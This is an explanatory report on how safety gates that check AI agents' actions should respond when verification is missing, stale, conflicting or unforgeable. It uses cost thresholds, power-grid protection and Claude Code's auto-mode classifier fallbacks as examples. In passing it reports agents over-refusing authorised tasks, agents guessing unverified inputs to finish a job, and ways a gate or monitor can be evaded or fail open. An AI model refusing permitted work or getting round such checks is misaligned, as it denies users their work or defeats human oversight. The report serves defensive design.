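# How safety gates on AI actions should respond when verification is missing or stale

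## What a safety gate does when it has no verdict

A safety gate checks an action that an AI system has decided to take and can stop it before it happens. Developers use gates with AI agents (language models that run commands, move money or edit records) and with machines such as driverless cars. Normally the gate evaluates each proposed action against some evidence and returns a verdict, allow or deny. Sometimes it cannot reach a verdict because a record is missing, a sensor reading is old, two sources disagree, or nobody can tell whether an approval is genuine, but the pending action still has to be handled somehow.

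An AI agent cleaning up a company's test systems might propose deleting a database. Company policy permits the deletion only if a separate checking service confirms that no live application uses the database and that a recent backup exists. If the service is down when the agent issues the command, the gate has no verdict on whether the deletion is safe.

The gate's designers could have prepared four responses. The gate can block the deletion, returning an error and leaving the database in place, which engineers call failing closed. It can hold the deletion for a limited time, say ten minutes, in case the service comes back. It can degrade, running a smaller action that needs less evidence, perhaps making a fresh backup and labelling the database for later removal. Or it can escalate, passing the decision to an on-call engineer with a note of which check did not complete.

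In the fifth outcome, called failing open, the deletion runs. Designers sometimes choose this for actions that can do little harm, but it also happens through neglect. If a programmer writes code that stops the command when the answer is "deny" but writes nothing for the case of no answer, the command goes ahead. Default settings can have the same effect. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) points out that on the code-hosting site GitHub, a required check that reports "skipped" or "neutral" counts as satisfied, so a check that examined nothing can open the gate just as a passed one does.

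Holding an action is harder to build than it sounds, because nothing behind the gate may run while the action is pending. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) tested agent frameworks for this, using small probes that involved no language model, and found five that let work behind the gate run anyway. The five run their tasks in quite different ways, so a single programming mistake is an unlikely explanation.

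### The parts of a gate

The deletion example has five parts. The proposed action is the exact command with its target. The evidence is the list of live applications and the backup record. The verdict is allow or deny. Enforcement is the component that lets the command through or stops it. The fallback is whatever happens when no verdict arrives.

Access-control engineers have long distinguished between most of these. *Attribute-Centric Authorization Language (ACAL) Version 1.0* (2026), a draft standard from the technical standards consortium OASIS, describes an information point that supplies facts, a decision point that evaluates them against the rules, and an enforcement point that acts on the result. The decision point can return Permit, Deny, NotApplicable (no rule covers the request) or Indeterminate (an error or a missing required fact stopped the evaluation).

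The draft leaves the basic enforcement point's behaviour on Indeterminate "undefined", so two products can both conform to it and do opposite things in the same outage. Other enforcement points have a default. In a 2011 exchange on the OASIS mailing list, a contributor concluded that a "deny-biased" one turns every Indeterminate into a denial, and that a "permit-biased" one analogously turns it into a permit. The first fails closed and the second fails open.

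### Judged unsafe, and not judged

A denial means the gate evaluated an action and rejected it, while a missing verdict means the gate did not complete its evaluation. Both may leave the database intact, so they are easy to confuse, but they call for different follow-up. An unevaluated deletion is worth retrying once the checking service recovers, whereas retrying a denied one unchanged makes little sense. An operator whose log shows only "blocked", forty times overnight, cannot tell whether the agent keeps proposing dangerous deletions or the checking service failed at midnight. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, describe a similar problem with agents that pause. A justified pause looks the same as a crash from outside, so they want every pause to leave a record of the unmet condition.

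The opposite mistake, treating a failed lookup as a confirmed "no", does more damage. Song (2026), in *Agentic Behavior Engineering*, describes systems that assume zero capacity when a facility database times out, or report no outage when the monitoring data is unreachable. Song proposes tagging each required piece of evidence as resolved, empty match (the lookup worked and found nothing), lookup error or stale. If any required item is not resolved, the system may only abstain or escalate, and it must name the item.

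The error is easy to make. Under the ACAL draft, a missing attribute evaluates to an empty collection by default, and to Indeterminate only if the policy's author has marked it as one that must be present. Suppose a rule denies the deletion whenever the list of live applications has any entries. If the list is missing and the author has kept the default, the list evaluates as empty and the rule does not deny the deletion.

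Some gates use voting rules that treat an action judged unsafe differently from one that nobody has properly judged. In *Executor-Side Progressive Risk-Gated Actuation for Agentic AI in Wireless Supervisory Control* (2026), several verifiers vote on a change to a wireless network. One veto rejects the change, and unanimous approval passes it. If there is no veto but approval isn't unanimous, or if no votes are cast, the change goes to a person.

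### Four defects of evidence

Evidence can be missing because the lookup of the backup record times out or because the record was never made. Sometimes the request itself is incomplete. In an example from Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, a user tells a payroll agent to give Sarah a bonus without saying which Sarah or how much. The remedy is to ask the user, because waiting won't supply the missing details.

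Evidence can be stale, meaning it was valid when gathered but may no longer be. For example, a manager might approve a deletion in the morning and withdraw the approval at noon, while the gate reads a copy saved at eleven. Designers usually set an age limit; Song's template contract rejects monitoring data more than 15 minutes old. But even fresh data can change between the check and the action, and that gap can matter when it lasts only milliseconds. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI* by having a second program change a live database just after the gate's last check. In 36 such episodes, every policy that relied only on earlier checks carried out the same twelve unsafe actions. A guard that re-read the whole safety condition inside the same database transaction as the write allowed no unsafe actions in any of the study's 216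 episodes, including these 36. Such a guard is possible only where the target system can evaluate the full condition itself, and a database that can check whether a column already exists may have no way to check whether a manager still approves.

Conflicting evidence is the third defect. The inventory lists no application that uses the database, while the network log shows a connection a minute ago. Agreement can be worse than a visible conflict if both sources copy from the same place. Zheng and colleagues found that two different verifier models approved 81.7% of unsafe proposals when both read from one stale upstream source, but 7.3% when one of them read an independent source. When every source was degraded, they approved 41.4% even with the independent source. The verifiers were small models, and in a separate test on financial tables, which they read badly, the independent source gave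 no advantage. Still, the main result is a good reason to count two checks that share a source as one.

Finally, evidence can be present, recent and uncontested but still unverifiable. For example, anyone could have written a line in the agent's working text that reads "approved by the database administrator". The gate in *Agentic process evidence* therefore requires a cryptographic signature from an authorised signer and compares a digital fingerprint of every log the evidence cites. If the signature fails or a log does not match, the gate blocks the action, as it does when there is no evidence.

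### Fail-safe, fail-secure and fail-operational

Blocking by default is an old principle in computer security. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) includes "fail-safe defaults" among its eight design principles and credits the idea to E. Glaser in 1965. Under this principle, a system grants access only under explicitly specified conditions. Saltzer and Schroeder argued that this makes mistakes easier to notice. A faulty mechanism that works by granting permission tends to refuse people it should admit, and they soon complain, whereas one that works by listing exclusions tends to admit people it should refuse, which may go unnoticed in normal use. Another of the eight principles, complete mediation, addresses stale approvals by requiring a system to check every access and to be sceptical of remembered results from earlier checks.

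The argument assumes that refusing is "a safe situation". For a file on a shared computer it mostly is, although Saltzer and Schroeder themselves counted denial of use among the three kinds of security violation. Elsewhere the assumption can fail badly. Consider an electrically locked door in an office building when the power goes out. A fail-safe door, in the engineer's sense, unlocks, because a failure must not endanger people. A fail-secure door stays locked, because a failure must not let intruders in. If a fire has cut the power, the fail-secure door keeps firefighters out and may keep occupants in; if a burglar has cut it, the fail-safe door lets the burglar walk through. It is the same door and the same fault, and the two requirements demand opposite things of it. (What Saltzer and Schroeder called fail-safe, a door engineer would call fail-secure, and the two vocabularies still collide.)

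Both terms rely on the idea of a safe state, a condition in which a system can remain without causing harm. A train's safe state is standing still with the brakes on. Air pressure holds the brakes off, so a burst air line stops the train without anyone having to decide to stop it. A hospital infusion pump's safe state has a time limit. The pump can stop and sound an alarm because the patient can usually do without the drug until a nurse arrives.

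An airliner at cruising altitude has no safe state to fall back on if its flight controls shut down. Systems like this have to be fail-operational, which means they keep working after a fault, usually through redundancy. Three identical units perform the same computation, and comparison logic discards a result that disagrees with the other two. After a second failure, the logic can still detect the disagreement, and the automatic system disconnects and hands control to the pilots.

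Blocking an action is safe only when doing nothing is safe. Blocking a database deletion leaves the database on disk, but blocking a steering command leaves a car moving at the same speed in its old direction. The right response therefore depends on how the harm of acting wrongly compares with the harm of not acting.

### Why designers fix the response beforehand, outside the model

An agent that has read the whole task may know more about this database than whoever wrote the rule six months ago, but leaving the choice to the agent means relying on the party whose action needs checking. Its training also favors finishing the job. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian call this "compliance bias": common benchmarks give an agent that guesses a missing value correctly the same credit as one that verified it, and an agent that stops to ask may get none.

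The same study also tested what happens when developers put the rule only in the agent's instructions. It used 144 simulated tasks in personnel and IT operations, of which 120 were hazardous because they lacked some input, confirmation or authorisation, and 24 were legitimate, with everything in order. With no rule, OpenAI's GPT-4o stopped at 53.3% of the hazardous tasks and completed 19 of the legitimate ones. With written instructions to pause, it stopped at 83.3% of the hazardous tasks but completed only one legitimate task, because it kept refusing actions that the user had already authorised. A check outside the model, which ran before each tool call, stopped 90.0% of the hazardous tasks and let 22 of the legitimate ones through. Written instructions improved both measures for GPT-5.4-mini and two Gemini models, so the case against relying on instructions is mainly that a team cannot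 know their effect without testing. The study is small, and newer models may follow such instructions better.

Better information does not remove the need for a gate either. Zheng and colleagues took 192 unsafe proposals and had the agent recheck the evidence before trying again. 92.2% of the proposals stayed unsafe when the agent used the same faulty source, and 69.8% stayed unsafe when it used an independent one. These agents were also small models, and stronger ones would presumably do better.

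One argument for enforcing rules outside the model applies however good the model is. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) applies to agents the classic criteria for a reference monitor, the mechanism in an operating system that checks every access to a resource. The monitor must be impossible to bypass, impossible to tamper with, and simple enough to verify. Rules in the model's input fail all three criteria because they are text like the rest of the input, and a hostile web page or document can add text that contradicts them. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) similarly distinguishes guardrails inside the model, which influence what the agent is disposed to do but guarantee nothing, from external ones, which limit what it can do.

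External enforcement covers only actions that pass through the gate, so a gate on the delete command does not stop a maintenance script from deleting the same database. If the gate is a language model, the text of the action it is judging can also mislead it.

A gate placed outside the model still needs a rule for what to do in an outage. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian note that deciding which actions need human approval is often a legal or commercial matter. The people entitled to make that decision are rarely available when a service times out, so designers specify the gate's response in advance for each action class, a group of actions with similar possible harms, reversibility and urgency. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) proposes a strict version for "skills", packaged instructions that an agent loads for a task. The gate's behaviour depends on how far the skill has been verified,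 and nobody can change it for a single call. While an unverified skill is active, every irreversible action goes to a person for approval.

For the database, such a rule might be to hold for ten minutes, then escalate to the engineer on call, and block if nobody answers within the hour. Holding and escalating both wait for something that may never come, so the last step has to be one the gate can carry out without further evidence or anyone's help.

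## How a response is chosen for each class of action

When the service that checks deletions is down, running the deletion and blocking it can both turn out to be mistakes. Let p be the chance that the unverified action is harmful, H the harm it does in that case, and D the loss if the gate refuses an action that was in fact fine. Running the action costs p × H on average, and blocking it costs (1 − p) × D. Blocking is therefore cheaper when p × H exceeds (1 − p) × D, which rearranges to:

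p > D / (D + H)

The fraction on the right is a threshold for doubt. The gate should let the action run when doubt is below the threshold and block it when doubt is above. Some invented dollar figures show how widely the threshold varies.

| Action | H | D | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a database | 1,000,000 | 200 | 0.0002 |
| Read a log | 10 | 5 | 0.33 |
| Brake a driverless car | 20,000 | 180,000 | 0.9 |

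Wrongly deleting a database destroys a live application's data, while wrongly refusing a deletion means paying for an idle database for another month. A wrong log read wastes a little computing time. Wrongly blocking the brake command is more dangerous than wrongly allowing it, because failing to brake risks a collision in front that is much worse than the bump from behind that needless braking might cause.

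Suppose p is 5% in all three cases. The expected loss is 50,000 from running the deletion and 190 from blocking it. For the log read, it is 0.50 from running and 4.75 from blocking, and for the brake command, 1,000 from running and 171,000 from blocking. So the gate should block the deletion and let the other two run, even though p is the same for each. For a given p, only the ratio of D to H matters, so a designer who can't estimate either value can still choose if they are sure that one is a thousand times the other.

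*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the point with a delivery address that an agent saved sixty days ago. The agent can reasonably send routine printed documents there without checking, but should confirm the address before shipping something valuable, even though the stored address is the same in both cases. The paper's formula differs slightly because it counts a loss from refusing whether or not the action was good, so the gate refuses when p exceeds D/H. This makes no practical difference for the deletion. For the log read, the threshold is 0.5 instead of 0.33, and for braking it is 9, which no probability can reach, so the gate would never block. The paper's formula fits when a refusal causes a loss either way, such as waking an engineer at three in the morning, but not when the loss depends on the action being good, such as missing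 a discount on a purchase that may not be sound.

### Holding, degrading and escalating

A hold is worth its cost only while the missing evidence is likely enough to arrive. In the deletion example, with p at 5%, blocking costs 190 dollars on average, so a working check that settled the matter would save 190. If the service has a 5% chance of coming back in any given minute, each minute of waiting is worth 9.50. Suppose the delay costs 1 dollar in the first minute, 2 in the second and so on, as other work queues up behind the deletion. The tenth minute would cost more than it is worth, so the hold should expire after nine. Even with a constant delay cost, a hold needs an expiry, since a service that has been down for an hour is usually less likely to return in the next minute than one that failed ten seconds ago.

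Holds can be very short. The external check that Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian built polls an unclear system state up to five times at half-second intervals. *RegenHarness* (2026), which concerns robots, limits recovery attempts for each action and for the whole task. The robot may look again, change its view or switch to another skill, but when it reaches a limit it must escalate or terminate. The harness can also forbid repeating a failed action without new evidence, so that a hold doesn't become an endless loop of retries.

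Waiting also makes sense only if the answer could change the decision. Suppose the available check is right 90% of the time. If it finds the deletion safe, the chance of harm falls from 5% to about 0.6%, which is still about thirty times the threshold. The gate would block the deletion whatever the result, so it should block at once. A safe result would justify the deletion only if the check were right more than 99.6% of the time. Wang and colleagues prove more generally that when a check is imperfect, there is a level of harm beyond which it is best to decline without checking.

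Wang and colleagues also tested this on ToolSandbox, a simulated environment for agents that use tools, after making some of the agent's stored facts wrong and some of the checks noisy. A policy of running every check still let harmful actions through in 23.7% of cases. Their own gate, which weighs the consequences and can decline to act, let none through and ran fewer checks. It also proceeded less often, in 44% of cases compared with 63% for the policy of running every check.

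A degraded action risks less harm than the full action but recovers only part of the benefit. It is better than blocking when its expected benefit exceeds its expected harm. Making a fresh backup and labelling the database might save 40 of the 200 dollars by speeding up a later deletion, at almost no risk. Another option is to prepare the full action without carrying it out. *CAGE-1* (Sure, 2026) describes a finance agent that prepares a 75,000-dollar payment without sending the instruction, and an access agent that drafts a permission change without writing it to the identity store. For physical systems, the degraded action may be just to take a new measurement. If a device has acknowledged a heating command but the temperature reading is stale, *ADF-EA* (2026), a design for agents that control equipment, allows the agent to measure again without repeating the heating. A degraded action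 gains nothing if it depends on the same missing record as the full action.

Escalation adds the reviewer's time, the wait for an answer, and the reviewer's mistakes. For the deletion, the mistakes matter most. Blocking costs 190 dollars on average, so a review that takes 40 dollars of an engineer's time is worthwhile only if she wrongly approves fewer than three in every thousand harmful deletions. She can't be that accurate with only the incomplete evidence the gate had, but she might be if she can inspect the backup herself. Escalation does better when running a bad action and blocking a good one are both expensive. Suppose a payment has a p of 10% and an H of 60,000 dollars, with D at 5,000 because a penalty falls due tonight. Running it costs 6,000 on average, and blocking it costs 4,500. A reviewer who approves one bad payment in twenty and never refuses a good one reduces the average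 cost to 340, including the review, provided she answers before midnight.

### Grouping actions by reversibility and urgency

Designers group actions with similar answers because nobody can do these sums separately for every command an agent might issue. H depends mostly on reversibility, since an action that is easy to undo rarely does great harm. In *Runtime Control for AI Agents* (2026), a registry marks each action as reversible, compensable (a refund can make up for a payment) or irreversible. At the same level of doubt, a gate can let a reversible action proceed under monitoring but may need to escalate an irreversible one.

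Urgency is how fast D grows. The idle database costs a few dollars a day, but nearly all the loss from a refused brake command occurs within a second or two. Urgency also limits which responses are possible, because there is no time to hold a brake command for nine minutes or send it to an engineer.

*CASEL* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) simulates a gate that picks the lowest-cost response allowed by an action's reversibility. The gate can run the action directly, verify it, try reversible changes in a sandbox (an isolated copy where mistakes do no damage), or ask a person to approve irreversible ones. Seriously harmful failures occurred in 7.0% of the simulated tasks, each twenty actions long, compared with 15.5% when verification was the only safeguard available, with the same amount of computing. A simpler gate, which ranked actions by probability times consequence and applied the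 strongest available safeguard to the riskiest, lowered the figure to 5.8% but sent 12.6% of actions to a person instead of 8.7%. The gain therefore came mostly from having different safeguards for different classes of action, and little from fine optimisation. The simulation used assumed success rates for each safeguard, including that human approval removes 96% of failures, so the results can be used to compare ways of allocating safeguards but not to predict how often a real gate would fail.

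A team could start from a table that pairs each class of action with each of the four defects of evidence, then adjust the table to its own costs.

| Action class | Missing | Stale | Conflicting | Unverifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless read (system log) | Run and record the gap | Run and record the age | Run and record both values | Run with sensitive fields masked |
| Reversible change (a label or setting) | Try it in a sandbox | Refresh, then run | Hold, then try it in a sandbox | Block |
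| Irreversible, can wait (deletion, large payment) | Hold, escalate, then block | Refresh; if that fails, hold, then block | Escalate with both sources | Block and alert |
| Urgent control (braking, cooling) | Run the simplest action that needs least evidence | Use the last value briefly, then degrade | Act on the reading whose error would do less harm | Ignore that source and use the others |

The columns differ because time affects each defect differently. An outage may end while the gate waits, and stale evidence can be refreshed. However, p rises as evidence ages, and the age limit has to suit the fact being checked. A disagreement between two sources seldom resolves on its own. An approval that nobody can authenticate may be a forgery, so it should raise p, and a hold would only give a forger time to try again.

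A cell can also hide a difference that matters to whoever acts on it. Song keeps abstaining, escalating and asking the requester to clarify as separate outcomes, because merging them hides whether the problem was with the evidence, the risk or the request. Song also leaves the designer to decide whether a successful search that found nothing counts as proof of absence, which depends on how much the source covers. For example, an inventory can show that no application uses the database only if it lists every application.

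### Where the estimates go wrong

The threshold is easy to calculate, but p is often hard to estimate. A designer only needs to know whether p is above or below the threshold, though this is much harder to establish for some thresholds than for others. After eight unverified log reads without harm, one can be 95% confident that p is below 0.33. Reaching the same confidence for the deletion's threshold of 0.0002 takes about 15,000 harmless unverified deletions, which no company is going to run just to find out. When p is unknown, it is sensible to assume the worst value the evidence allows, which for the deletion means blocking. Zhang and colleagues had a similar problem when they sought a statistical guarantee on the average loss from actions that the gate runs directly. Even with 40,000 calibration records, the margin for error was too wide to certify the strictest limits they tried.

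The average D can mislead too, because checks often fail just when the action is most needed. Suppose an agent is deciding whether to restart a failed server, and a wrong restart costs 5,000. On a normal day the delay costs 200, so the threshold is about 0.04. But if the fault that stopped the server also took down the checking service, customers may be offline and the delay may cost 20,000, which would raise the threshold to 0.8. A rule written for the normal day would block the restart during the outage. D should therefore reflect the conditions in which the gate is likely to have no verdict.

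When an adversary can disable the check, a missing verdict is evidence that the action is malicious. Suppose one proposed action in a thousand is malicious, the check fails by accident 1% of the time, and an attacker can always make it fail. About 9% of the actions that reach the gate without a verdict are then malicious, some ninety times the usual rate. If the gate fails open, an attacker can get an action through by disabling the check. If it fails closed, the attacker can stop legitimate work the same way. Designers should therefore ask what someone would gain by forcing each fallback. For deletions and payments, forcing a block gains the attacker only a delay, which is usually worth less than getting the action through. For urgent actions, a block may be what the attacker wants, so those need a second source of evidence that the attacker can't reach by the same route.

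The formula also considers each action separately. Zhang and colleagues tried to correct this by setting a limit on each task's total risk and no longer running actions directly once the limit was reached. With the same amount of computing, the share of tasks with a serious failure rose from 7.0% to 11.8%, because low-risk actions late in the task received extra scrutiny that would have been more useful elsewhere.

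Refusals add up differently, because each one can cost more when many happen at once. Suppose a supermarket chain's ordering agents share one checking service. A wrong order costs 10,000 dollars and a refused one costs 50, because a neighbouring shop can lend stock, so the threshold is 0.005. If the service fails and four hundred shops refuse orders at once, no neighbour has stock to lend and each refusal might cost 5,000 dollars. The threshold then rises to 0.33, even though the orders are the same. Escalation can also fail when everyone needs the same few reviewers, as happened when Waymo's driverless taxis sent too many requests for human confirmation during a San Francisco blackout.

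### Dependability and security on the power grid

Power engineers have long had to weigh the same two mistakes. A protective relay watches a line or a generator and disconnects it, or "trips" it, when readings point to a fault. SEL (2007), a white paper from a relay manufacturer, uses "dependability" for tripping whenever there is a fault in the relay's own zone and "security" for not tripping otherwise. It states that no scheme can have the maximum of both. A dependable relay corresponds to a gate that rarely lets a harmful action through, and a secure one to a gate that rarely refuses a good one. (Computer engineers would expect "security" to mean nearly the opposite.)

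Two relays protecting the same power line illustrate the trade-off. Suppose each misses 1% of real faults and trips falsely on 1% of harmless disturbances, independently of the other. If either relay alone can trip the line, the pair misses only 0.01% of faults but trips falsely on about 2% of harmless disturbances. If both must agree, the pair misses about 2% of faults and trips falsely on only 0.01% of harmless disturbances. Which wiring is better depends on whether a missed fault or a needless disconnection does more harm, and that comparison of H with D changes if many lines disconnect together.

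At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power, affecting more than 50 million people. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), the official investigation by Europe's grid operators and regulators, describes it as the continent's first blackout caused by overvoltage. Reactive power is a part of alternating current that does no net work but influences voltage, and equipment that absorbs it lowers the voltage. When high voltage made a relay disconnect a plant that was absorbing reactive power, the grid lost that absorption along with the plant's electricity, so the voltage rose further at the neighbouring plants' relays.

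The first large trip came at 12:32:57 near Granada and removed 355 megawatts. *The Iberian Blackout* (Albustami and Taha, 2025) reports that the plants involved had been absorbing 165 megavars of reactive power and that the 400-kilovolt network there was at 417.9 kilovolts, below even the 420-kilovolt ceiling used in most of Europe. But a relay acts on the voltage at its own measuring point, which can be too high on the far side of a transformer while the main network is within limits. Nineteen seconds later, 727 megawatts disconnected near Badajoz, followed within two seconds by 928 more across five provinces. By 12:33:19 the peninsula was falling out of step with the rest of Europe.

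Some of those disconnections should not have happened. ENTSO-E found that many protection settings didn't meet the applicable requirements or didn't match what the system needed. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that some generators were set to trip below the required voltage, and that some tripped without the delay that lets a brief spike pass. In gate terms, they blocked when they should have held. An earlier inquiry, ACER's *Final report on the power system separation of Iberia from Continental Europe* (2022), had already called it essential to avoid tripping generators connected to local distribution networks.

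Correct settings would also have left little margin. Spanish rules let the 400-kilovolt network reach 435 kilovolts at times, while generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440, depending on their age. The voltage had also begun climbing before the Granada trip. Large renewable plants cut their output by about 500 megawatts in under a minute, and under the rules their absorption of reactive power fell with it. Conventional power stations gave less voltage support than they should have. Operators had connected only about 58% of the capacity of shunt reactors, coils that absorb reactive power, and had to switch in the rest by hand. EPRI, an electricity research institute, treats the disconnections as symptoms of a systemic problem with voltage control.

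The Government of Spain's *Non-confidential version of the report of the committee* (2025) nevertheless calls the "chain reaction" of overvoltage and disconnection the ultimate cause. The two judgements are compatible, because weak voltage control left the grid vulnerable and the trips then turned high voltage into a collapse within about twenty seconds. ENTSO-E's panel names no single root cause, and its simulations indicate that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. The protective disconnections therefore contributed to the blackout in Spain and Portugal but were not its only cause.

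Another protective measure may have made things worse, according to the government's committee. As the grid failed, automatic schemes cut off customers to balance lost generation. They worked as designed, but they were designed for a shortage of power, and the emergency was excess voltage. Cutting demand reduces the load on the lines, which can raise the voltage further.

Unlike the gates in this report, the relays had a reading and reached a verdict. The blackout is therefore evidence about the harm simultaneous refusals cause, but we can learn little from it about missing evidence. Each plant's trip made sense for its owner, because staying connected put expensive equipment at risk, while disconnecting meant losing some sales. The owner's D left out the grid's losses. Gates that share a checking service are even more tightly linked than the relays, since one failure removes every verdict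 at once. Albustami and Taha propose working out in advance which relays would trip after a first one does. A team with many gates could do the equivalent by switching off the shared service in a test and counting what stops.

### Blocking everything, or choosing by class

A designer could block every action that has no verdict instead of choosing a response for each class. For most of what office agents do, D is small and H is uncertain, so a careful calculation would usually lead to a block anyway. A single rule also has advantages that the calculation leaves out. It is easy to test, and nobody can defeat it by putting an irreversible action in the wrong class. Its mistakes tend to be noticed sooner, for the reason Saltzer and Schroeder gave. An attacker who disables the check can only cause a stoppage.

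But blocking an action can itself cause a disaster, as it can with a brake command, and blocking everything at once removes any slack that would have limited the harm from each refusal. If the checking service fails and the gate blocks even log reads, an agent can't read the logs that would show why the service failed. Excessive refusal is already a problem with agents. With no added safety rule, Claude Opus 4.6 completed only 29.2% of the properly authorised tasks in a test by Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, who describe an agent that achieves perfect safety by refusing everything as "broken". People who depend on a gate that blocks everything will look for a way around it, and they may find one that also skips the checks on deletions.

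Where doing nothing is safe, it is better to block any unclassified action and make exceptions class by class. AWS's *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy* describes a commercial version of this. A policy engine outside the agent denies actions by default, and a new agent may only read and list until a sustained good record earns it permission to write. A team that wants an exception for when a gate has no verdict should have to write down its estimates of H and D, including D when every gate of that kind refuses at once. Cars and aircraft can't use this default, so their designers have to find and test an action that the machine can still carry out on poor evidence before it goes into service.

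## Coding agents when the reviewing model gives no verdict

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer. In Manual mode, it asks the developer before most actions that could change something. In auto mode, which Anthropic introduced in March 2026, a second model, the classifier, does most of that checking. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* presented the mode as a middle path between constant requests for approval and a setting that skips permission checks. In August, auto mode became the default for new sessions on several paid plans.

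The classifier can time out, return an answer that Claude Code can't read, or fail to receive the request. Anthropic's documentation describes how Claude Code responds in each case, and notes on successive versions show which responses the company later decided were wrong.

### Which actions need a verdict

According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code checks each action in a fixed series of steps and stops at the first step that settles it. It starts with rules written by a user or administrator. A rule can allow a particular command, such as the one that runs a project's tests, forbid it, or always ask about it. Most rules take effect at once, with no model involved. Auto mode suspends any rule broad enough to permit almost anything, such as one that allows every Python command, because it would let the most dangerous commands skip review.

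Next, Claude Code allows reads and ordinary file edits inside the working directory, the folder that holds the project. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that developers can check these edits afterwards through version control, which keeps earlier copies of each file. Edits to a few protected files, such as Claude Code's own settings, still need review, and Claude Code prompts the user at the first read outside the working directory.

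Nearly everything else, in practice shell commands and network operations, goes to the classifier. This order limits what an outage can stop. With the classifier down, the agent can still read logs, search the code and write a fix, though it may not be able to run the command that deploys it. Rules that forbid a command also keep working, because they don't depend on the classifier.

Anthropic deliberately leaves the output of the agent's actions out of the review requests that Claude Code itself sends to the classifier. Those requests contain the user's messages, the project's written instructions and most of the agent's actions. Hostile text in a file or web page therefore can't reach the classifier directly. But a harmless command can depend on information the classifier didn't receive. Suppose the agent looks up an old build folder, stores its name in a variable, and then issues a command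 to force-delete the folder named in that variable. The classifier blocks the command because it can't determine what would be deleted. The block clears if the user names the exact folder, or if the agent reissues the command with the folder's name written out.

Sometimes Claude Code fetches the missing evidence itself. Before a command that could discard unsaved code changes, it checks whether there are any and shows the classifier the result.

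A missing instruction from the user is harder to notice than a missing verdict. If the user writes "don't push until I've reviewed this", the classifier blocks pushes (uploads of the code to a shared repository). It rereads that instruction from the conversation at every check, so the instruction may be lost when Claude Code replaces older messages in a long conversation with a summary. The classifier then returns an ordinary verdict, without an error and without the user's objection in its input, much as an access rule can treat a missing list as an empty one. Anthropic advises anyone who needs a guarantee to write a fixed rule instead.

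### When the review fails

| Event | If a user can answer | If nobody can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier unavailable, or its answer unreadable | Deny; the agent can retry | Deny; the agent can retry |
| Safety filter refuses the review request | Deny; the agent moves on | Deny; the agent moves on |
| Conversation too long to review, and Claude Code can't shorten it | Ask the user | Deny; the run continues |
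| Three blocks in a row, or twenty in total | Ask the user | Deny; the run continues |
| Ten responses in a row with no verdict, under server-side review | Stop the turn | End the run with an error |

According to Anthropic's guide to error messages, when the classifier is unavailable, auto mode denies the action with a message that it cannot determine the action's safety, and the agent usually retries on its own. The denial works like a short hold, except that the agent has to resubmit the action. If retries keep failing, Anthropic suggests continuing with read-only tasks and returning to the blocked action later. Auto mode also denies the action if the classifier's answer is unreadable, and a second attempt usually succeeds.

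Some failures do not go away with time. On Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that hosts models, an account without access to the classifier model gets the same failure on every retry until someone grants access. Before Claude Code version 2.1.216, an expired login token also made every review request fail, so auto mode denied every action that needed review until something refreshed the token. Claude Code now refreshes the token and repeats the request once. Auto mode still denies these actions when review fails, but Anthropic removed a common cause of those failures. This is often the better fix when a gate that fails closed stops too much work.

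The safety filter, which is separate from auto mode, screens requests to Anthropic's models and can refuse a review request because of something earlier in the conversation. Retrying is useless because the same content would trigger the filter again. Claude Code denies the action, tells the agent that the denial doesn't mean the action was judged dangerous, and directs it to other tasks. A user who needs the action can switch to a mode that allows manual approval or start a new conversation without the triggering content. Before version 2.1.225, Claude Code counted these refusals as blocks and sent the agent the same message as for a real block. The release notes copied in NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.225* list the change as a fix.

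Anthropic has also changed what Claude Code does when a conversation becomes too long for the classifier to read. In May 2026, according to Anthropic's *Error reference*, Claude Code asked the user to decide, or aborted the run if no user was present. The stated reason for aborting was that retrying could not succeed because the conversation only grows. Claude Code now tries to shorten the conversation first so that the classifier can read it. If that fails, it asks the user, or skips the action and continues if the run is unattended.

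Under the newer server-side review, Anthropic's servers check actions as part of the same requests that run the agent. If the server gives no verdict on an action, Claude Code denies it, sometimes after a countdown that delays the next attempt. After ten responses in a row without a verdict, Claude Code stops the turn, which is the agent's work before the user's next input. Versions before 2.1.280 had no such limit, so an agent with a faulty connection could keep proposing actions and having them denied.

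A server can fail to review a whole session, rather than just give no verdict on one action, if a company's proxy strips out the review results. Claude Code then normally goes back to sending its own classifier requests, so the actions still get reviewed. Anthropic (2026) narrowed this fallback on 6 November for some sessions that have telemetry or remotely controlled features turned off. In those sessions, Claude Code now asks the user about actions the server can't check, or denies them, unless the user has chosen the older classifier. The same release added a setting that turns permission prompts into denials, so that a session doesn't wait for an absent user.

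If a hook, a script the user has installed, alters a command after the server has reviewed it, Claude Code can deny the command because the review no longer covers what would run. The agent can then submit the altered command for a new review.

Claude Code does fail open in one place. When an agent delegates part of a task to a subagent, the classifier reviews the subagent's work before the main agent reads the report. If the classifier is unavailable for that review, Claude Code delivers the report with a note to verify the work first. This is easier to defend than running an unreviewed command, because the subagent's individual actions have already been through the same gate and withholding the report would waste legitimate work. But it is a weaker safeguard than blocking, because it relies on the main agent to follow the note.

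### Limits on repeated blocks

Auto mode pauses and manual prompts return after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Blocks are real verdicts, but a run of them suggests a problem with either the agent or the review. In Anthropic's March test on 10,000 actions by its own employees' agents, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. If such errors were independent, three in a row would occur about once in sixteen million sets of three. Errors are not independent in practice, and Anthropic notes that repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks information about the user's systems. An agent pushing towards something the user wouldn't want could produce the same pattern, so it makes sense to involve a person.

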